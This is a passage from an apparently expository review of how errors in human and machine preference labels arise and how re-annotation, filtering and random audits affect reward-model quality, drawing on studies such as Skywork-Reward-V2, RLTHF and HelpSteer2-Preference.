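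Everyone saw the same ten tables, so a type of error may seem hard to catch partly because it appeared in a hard table. But the result is what one would expect of a property that is hard to see. Review works well for wrong digits but poorly for mistakes that take understanding to recognise.

Some participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for who the participants were and how long they took. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors but rejected more correct figures.

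Designers can measure anchoring by hiding the earlier label from some annotators. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) did this for labels of objects in images, comparing judgements made with a proposed label, as was normal, to a small set made without one. Annotators leaned towards the proposal in some datasets, by an amount that depended on how ambiguous the object looked. A statistical correction reduced the bias by up to about half. At best, such a correction restores the judgement people would have made without the proposal, which may also be wrong.

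A language model used as the reviewer can also be swayed by an earlier label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1, by now an old model, classified 219 items with 76% accuracy, which fell to 68% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. Accuracy still fell by about 5 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but it did not fall measurably when the prompt warned the model about the earlier label. These results cover only one task and one model, so designers would need to test such a warning on their own data.

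### Starting from a machine's marks

When a program makes the first pass, all the reviewers of an item may start from the same mistakes. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested this with 21 professional translators and English-to-German translations. They used the method from *Error Span Annotation* (2024), in which annotators mark errors and their severity but not their category, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. One group worked from scratch. For another, a program based on GPT-4 marked likely errors first, and the translators edited its marks before giving a score. The researchers chose a program that tends to mark too much, reasoning that people can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missing one.

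The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because there were more marks. The time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Riley's team also found that automatic marks reduced the time by 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

In Zouhar's study, translators working from scratch marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage. The program marked 1.51, and translators who edited its marks finished with 1.63. In Riley's study, people marked far more errors than the programs did, although one of the programs was the same GPT-4 system. The studies used different texts, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a program looks more thorough when it's compared with less thorough people. The extra marks in Zouhar's study could be errors that unaided translators missed, or false alarms that the editors didn't bother to delete.

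Annotators can agree more without scoring more accurately. When translators started from a program's error marks, the correlation between two people's overall scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between scores calculated from their marks rose from 0.327 to 0.671. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the second rise to the shared marks, but they treat the first as a sign of quality because people assigned the overall scores themselves. However, both people had just studied the same marks, so an error marked by mistake could have lowered both of their scores.

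A comparison with an outside evaluation is more convincing. Other professional translators had already annotated the same translations in full for the WMT competition, without seeing the program's marks. Scores for individual passages matched that evaluation better when translators started from the program's marks than when they worked without them. This suggests that at least some of the extra marks identified real errors.

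The researchers also checked whether translators still read the text that the program hadn't marked. They replaced part of some translations with nonsense, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and left the nonsense unmarked. Translators who had the program's marks marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those working alone, so they were still reading the unmarked text. But they scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those working alone, perhaps because the program's other marks made their overall scores less sensitive to the damage. Nonsense is also much easier to notice than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

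The program marked nothing in 24% of passages, and translators left 88% of those unmarked too. The researchers suggest skipping the passages the program leaves unmarked, which would save nearly a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of translation systems. This is risky when the property is hard to see. An unmarked passage may have no errors, or the program and the reviewer may both have missed them, and skipping the passage removes the chance to find out which.

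Zouhar and colleagues found one sign that the program's preferences had carried over to the translators who edited its marks. Both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and the program was built on GPT-4. The researchers recommend using a different model to mark errors. The same advice applies when a model marks faults in answers from a related policy, because both may treat the same false claims as true.

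### Returning to one's own judgement

Designers could instead ask the original annotators to look again, but people often judge the same item differently the second time. In *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, Lyberg (1986) describes census clerks who sorted the same records twice, three weeks apart, and put some of them in different categories. Expert clerks did the same in a later census, although their codes were used as the correct answers for measuring everyone else's errors. Such inconsistency can look like real change. An early study of the Swedish labour force survey found that only 40% of apparent moves between major occupational groups had happened, and the rest were coding errors. Likewise, a label that changes in a second round hasn't necessarily been corrected.

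Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, ran a second round of annotation after four months. Three annotators had rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). The researchers picked 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 others as a control. Two of the annotators then rated these 250 texts again without seeing their earlier scores. Both recognised some of the texts but said they didn't remember how they had rated them.

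The correlation between the two annotators on these texts rose from 0.148 (from the paper's results table) to 0.678 in the second round. Most of this rise is probably regression to the mean. The researchers had chosen texts where the first scores disagreed, and some of those disagreements came from chance lapses that were unlikely to recur. The second round brought agreement on these texts roughly up to the level the same annotators had reached across all 1,000 texts in the first round, a correlation of 0.627.

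That is still useful if the first scores contained lapses. The researchers could check whether the second scores were better by comparing both sets with a new annotator's scores. They did recruit a fourth annotator, whose scores on the 250 texts correlated at 0.420 and 0.403 with the second-round scores of two original annotators. But they compared these figures with the correlations among the original annotators, which were low because of how the researchers had chosen the texts. It would be fairer to compare them with the fourth annotator's correlations with the same two people's first scores. One annotator also said that after several subjective texts in a row, she had probably rated the next ones as more objective. A second batch made up mostly of disputed texts could therefore shift the scores by itself.

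In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), twenty people each compared 600 pairs of app screens designed by AI. Thirteen of them returned to the 106 pairs on which the group had split almost evenly. They saw which screen they had chosen, wrote a short reason and could change their minds. They kept 92.7% of their choices, although they spent two to three minutes on each pair, compared with 15 to 24 seconds the first time.

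These may have been stable tastes, since people disagreed about matters such as dark or light colours, which have no right answer. But the same result would appear if people simply defended whatever was recorded as their choice, as many did in the choice-blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*. Peng and colleagues wanted to learn the reasons behind the choices, and they had no group that judged the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Their study therefore doesn't show that written reasons can correct preference labels, or that reasons can't help when there is a fact to check.

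### From marked errors to preference labels

The best evidence for review-and-edit comes from professional translators who mark errors regularly. Riley and colleagues caution that less experienced annotators may behave differently, and that their results cover only news articles and two reasonably good programs. The task format also makes the method harder to apply to preference labels. A translator who reviews a page of marks can leave the correct ones alone and add an error that the first person missed, but a reviewer of a preference label can only keep or reverse it. The label doesn't show which faults the first annotator noticed, so the reviewer doesn't know where to look next.

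Designers could make the two tasks more alike by having the first annotator mark faults in both answers before choosing between them. A reviewer could then add missing faults and revise the choice. In Riley's study, a formula turned the translators' marks into a ranking of each pair of translations, and agreement on those rankings rose after review. This is somewhat encouraging, but nobody in the study chose between two outputs directly.

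The right kind of second round depends on what went wrong in the first.

| Problem with the first labels | Suitable second round | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors that a reader could see | Review-and-edit of marked faults, preferably by another person | False marks that reviewers keep |
| Carelessness | Independent relabelling, with the majority deciding | Items on which most annotators are wrong |
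| Anchoring on an earlier label or a machine's suggestion | New annotators who judge before they see it | The extra cost, and errors of their own |
| A missing view | New labels made with a better display, which replace the old ones | Affected items that nobody finds |

When errors come from carelessness, independent relabeling can take only modestly more work than reviewing the old labels. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong at random, and new annotators are also right 80% of the time. Designers could collect one new label for every item, and a third label only where the old and new ones differ. That takes 132 new labels and leaves about 90 items right. A reviewer who sees the old labels, catches half of the errors and wrongly changes two correct labels would leave 88 right after 100 reviews. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of the errors, 82 would be right. The choice between relabeling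 and review therefore depends on how strongly the old labels anchor people.

Designers can also protect annotators partially against anchoring. Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* saw the language model's output only after recording their own judgement, so they could compare the two and the researchers kept a record of judgements made independently of the model. Designers can also hold back critiques, quotations and earlier human labels until after the first judgement, and measure how often people then change a right answer to a wrong one.

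When designers don't know which problem they have, they can test three kinds of second round on a sample of pairs that experts have verified. One group relabels the pairs with the old display, another reviews the old labels, and a third relabels with more evidence on the screen. If accuracy rises only in the third group, the first annotators couldn't see the property, and collecting more votes with the old display would waste money.

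## Has re-annotating preference data produced better reward models?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, reports an experiment close to this three-way test on preference labels. The reward model improved much more when annotators could look things up than when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. This is fairly good evidence that re-annotation can help if it gives annotators more information. Three other projects seem to offer similar evidence, but one corrected labels without human annotators, another simulated its human corrections, and the third collected both sets of labels in the same sitting.

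### Correcting labels by a vote of reward models

The earliest project collected no new judgements. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, in a different order for each model. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, so the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even though they had trained on the annotator's label for that pair. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

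In a validation set, the original labels matched GPT-4's on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages and on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The team then flipped the labels on the 10% of training pairs with the lowest averages, trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy. GPT-4 judged this policy's answers less harmful than those of a policy trained on the original labels in 66% of comparisons, and more harmful in 10%. On helpfulness, each policy won 20% of comparisons.

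The team added no new human judgements or extra data, so neither can explain the gain in harmlessness. The method finds labels that conflict with the general pattern in the data, so it works when that pattern is right. Suppose the longer answer is the accurate one in 70 of 100 pairs, and annotators label all 70 correctly. In the other 30 pairs, they wrongly choose the longer answer 20 times and correctly choose the shorter one 10 times. That makes 80 correct labels. But 90 of the 100 labels favour the longer answer, so reward models trained on them will probably learn to prefer length, and the 10 labels that favour the shorter answer will look like mistakes. Flipping those 10 makes every label fit the models' preference but reduces the number of correct labels from 80 to 70.

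GPT-4's labels are only a partial check on this, because GPT-4 may favour the same cues as the annotators. Nobody in the study fact-checked the answers.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

Asking a person about the suspicious labels is a natural improvement on flipping them all. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Microsoft that starts with AI-generated labels and sends a small share of the pairs to people.

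GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by score difference, which measures how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Plotted from strongest agreement to strongest disagreement, the score differences fall steeply, level off and fall steeply again. The method keeps the labels before the elbow, the point where the first steep drop ends. It automatically flips a label if the reward model disagrees with it at least as strongly as the model agrees with labels at the elbow. People start labelling at that threshold, among pairs where the model disagrees less strongly or scores the two responses about equally.

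The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that the current model supports. The cycle then repeats. To save effort, the researchers ran it on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data (about 6,500). The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries.

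However, the researchers simulated the human corrections using labels already in the dataset, often ones they had altered. Before the experiment, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped those it disagreed with, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summarisation data. They took this step from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and treated the resulting labels as correct throughout.

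An accuracy of 89.6% therefore means agreement with labels that had already been processed with a reward model. These are easier for another reward model to learn than the original labels, and they keep any cue the first model had picked up. The 6% figure is also optimistic, because the researchers needed every human label in the dataset to make the answer key. In a real project, annotators would make mistakes on the pairs they received, probably more than usual because the method selects difficult pairs. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the original labels tend to occur in those same pairs, which is why they altered the labels.

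The experiment still helps separate the effect of the added labels from the effect of filtering. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, starting from labels by GPT-4o mini, a weaker model.

| Version of the method | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without extra weight or strict filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
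| Human labels, with extra weight and strict filtering | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Filtering alone had almost no effect, as did adding labels without filtering and extra weight. A few thousand corrections can easily be outweighed by tens of thousands of labels that still contain the original mistakes. Designers who re-annotate a small share of their data may therefore see no improvement even if every correction is right.

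Filtering probably also explains why a policy trained on RLTHF's labels for HH-RLHF did better than one trained on the full answer key. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the first policy beat a baseline in 58.1% of comparisons and the second beat the same baseline in 55.7%. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the 2.4-point difference to leaving out noisy pairs. Better human judgement can't explain it, because RLTHF's corrections came from that same answer key.

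A policy trained with the same number of randomly chosen corrections won 52.5%. This suggests that choosing the pairs carefully helps, but the paper doesn't describe giving the random corrections the same extra weight or filtering, so the comparison may overstate that benefit.

### Ratings and preferences from the same sitting

Nvidia published the preferences in its HelpSteer2-Preference dataset after the ratings for the same answers, but annotators gave both in a single task (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). They rated two answers on five scales, including helpfulness and correctness, then said which was better and by how much, and wrote down why. Three to five people judged most pairs. The preferences are a second measurement by the same people with the same display, so they can't show what a fresh look or better evidence would add.

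Asking annotators to choose between two answers added some information beyond the helpfulness ratings. Annotators could not declare a tie, although they could reject both answers as invalid. When the two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But the preferences mostly matched the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness.

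The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety, mathematics and programming. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained only on preferences scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then the preferences gave 93.7, which would be about 21 more correct answers than ratings alone if all comparisons counted equally. Adding preferences helped only when the training loss gave more weight to strong preferences. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, it lowered the score slightly, to 92.7. The published model scored 94.1, but the last 0.4 points came from a mathematical adjustment to the trained model that involved no new labels.

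The written reasons did not help. A model that learned to write a reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while a similar model that learned only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The experiment used about 6,600 training pairs and free-form reasons, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from more structured explanations.

The researchers also filtered the labels heavily. For each pair they kept the three most similar judgements, then dropped the pair if even those differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise is automatic, because the rule keeps judgements for being similar. For example, if four annotators score a pair −3, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the rule discards the −3 and records a preference for the second answer. If the annotator who gave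 the −3 was the only one who checked a drug dose in the answers, the filter has removed the best judgement.

RewardBench can't show whether re-annotation has produced better reward models, and some of its labels come from GPT-4. On a difficult part of the benchmark, Nvidia's model came within 2.2 points of a rival where people had supplied the labels, but trailed by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had. The researchers suspect that the rival had trained on GPT-4's judgements. If so, a reward model can score well on such a benchmark by imitating the model that labelled it.

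### Annotators with search engines and AI assistants

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Over 99% of the pairs included AI-written text. For each pair in the first stage, language models wrote notes on the task type, whether the pair had an objective answer, how controversial it was, which qualities the user probably wanted and how to judge that pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, then checked a selection of pairs.

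The protocol required annotators to use a search engine when a judgement depended on facts. For code, they had to get an AI system to run the program and check the result. They could consult leading chatbots but could not leave the decision to them. Each check took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents.

To find out which part of this mattered, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

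| What annotators could use | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model, before this annotation) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, with the notes, a search engine and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before re-annotation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from an ordinary second look could therefore be chance, and the additional 0.7 points from the notes are barely outside that range. The 2.1 points from the tools are harder to attribute to chance. Some of that gain could still come from practice, if annotators used the tools last, or from discarding pairs they couldn't decide.

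The improvement might also have come more from the AI assistants than from the people. In a related test, labels from language models alone raised the starting model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. But the language models the team used early on apparently had no search engine, so the difference may partly reflect the better evidence people had. For pairs with objective answers, an AI system had often marked each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator looked. This saves time, but Jain's raters followed that kind of verdict too readily.

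A longer comparison separates the effect of human guidance from the effect of more data. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained reward models on the same growing pool of pairs, treated in different ways. With the original labels, the final score was 72.2. Filtering by language models and a reward model, with no human input, raised it to 74.2, and adding back the rejected pairs with their labels flipped raised it only to 74.5. When human-checked examples guided the filtering, the score was 79.0, and adding back the flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in a further stage didn't improve on the starting model, so volume alone can't explain the gains.

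Human annotators checked only a small part of the final dataset. They completed 2,000 to 3,000 checks a week for about nine months, roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, while the final training set had 26 million pairs. In the second stage, the team used a reward model trained on the human-checked pairs, together with other models, to decide which of the remaining labels to keep.

The researchers tested these decisions on random samples. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the two main reward models had kept and 92% of those they had flipped. When two older reward models made the decisions instead, the figures were 71% and 60%, so training on the human-checked pairs had evidently helped the newer models. But the paper doesn't report the sample size or what the checkers could look up. An error rate of 14% would mean about 3.6 million wrong labels among 26 million, although some of the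 disagreements must be matters of taste.

Skywork's finished reward model did well on one test of a hard-to-see property. RM-Bench contains pairs that differ in small details, such as a changed word that makes a statement false, and in its hardest version the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 86.5% of these harder pairs, while its earlier model of the same size scored 49.3%. This is much better evidence than a higher score on general preferences. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the human checks, because the new model also had far more training data, and the only published scores from the experiment with the three sets of pairs are averages.

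### When annotators and models make the same mistake

All four projects used disagreement to decide which labels to correct, check or discard. This finds many careless errors with little effort. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement, so using disagreement also selects some of the harder pairs. But it misses errors that arise when annotators and models rely on the same cue.

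Suppose a reward model agrees with the labels on 90,000 of a dataset's 100,000 pairs and disagrees on the other 10,000. Suppose also that 5% of the labels it agrees with are wrong, as are 40% of those it disagrees with. If perfect annotators relabel the 10,000 pairs, they will correct 4,000 errors. The 4,500 errors left in the unchecked pairs are more dangerous, because the reward model has already learned to agree with them. A second reward model trained on the corrected data will probably agree with them too, so repeating the process won't find them.

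A low rate of suspicious labels is equally hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports flagging 1,013 of 28,264 labels (3.6%) in HelpSteer, an earlier human-labelled dataset. That could mean the labels are good, or that many errors follow a pattern the model has learned.

Skywork's first stage partly avoids the problem by starting from known errors instead of the model's doubts. For each human-checked pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the human label. The method then looks for k similar pairs in the unchecked data, where

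k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The method collects eight similar pairs for each pair the model gets wrong, however confident the model was, and one for each pair where the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%. Language models then relabel the collected pairs, guided by human-checked examples.

Human-checked pairs can expose a shared mistake only if they include an example of it. Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, which may have removed some of the most useful examples. In the second stage, the team did not relabel pairs when its best reward model already agreed with the existing label.

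Before the first round of RLTHF, people review less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the pairs on which the reward model agrees most strongly with GPT-4o. This review is meant to catch a badly written prompt, but it could also expose a shared cue if the reviewers had better evidence than GPT-4o.

### Random audits and what they cost

Designers can find shared errors by auditing a random sample of all the labels, including those on which every annotator and model agrees. The auditors need a display that shows more than the original annotators saw, and they should judge each pair before seeing its label.

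In the example above, an audit of 400 random pairs from the unchecked 90,000 would find about 20 wrong labels, for an estimated error rate of 5% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the auditors found no errors, the true rate would probably be below 0.75%. Either way, designers would learn whether they have a serious problem that they can't detect from disagreement.

An audit is expensive because each pair takes so long to check. If an expert needs half an hour per pair and earns 60 dollars an hour, 400 pairs cost 12,000 dollars. The same money would buy about 17,000 of Skywork's checks at 70 cents each. An audit also corrects very few labels directly, since it covers only 400 pairs. It is worth the money if the errors share a feature that designers can search for. For example, if 15 of the 20 wrong labels favour a long answer with a wrong dose, designers can re-annotate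 every pair that mentions a dose.

A purely random sample may miss errors concentrated in a small part of the data. If 2% of pairs concern medicine, a sample of 400 will contain only about eight medical pairs. Designers can instead audit 200 medical pairs and 200 others, then weight the two error rates by 2% and 98% to estimate the rate for the whole dataset. The sample is no larger, but they have to suspect in advance that the medical pairs contain more errors.

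Designers can test whether corrected labels also produce a better reward model by training two models on the same pairs, one with the old labels and one with the new. Keeping the number of pairs fixed rules out the effect of extra data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a similar control to study machine labels. It takes 155,577 human-labelled pairs from LMArena, makes a copy labelled by an AI system, and samples about 77,000 pairs from each. For a hard-to-see property, designers would also need to test both models on audited pairs that neither had trained on, rather than against the old labels.
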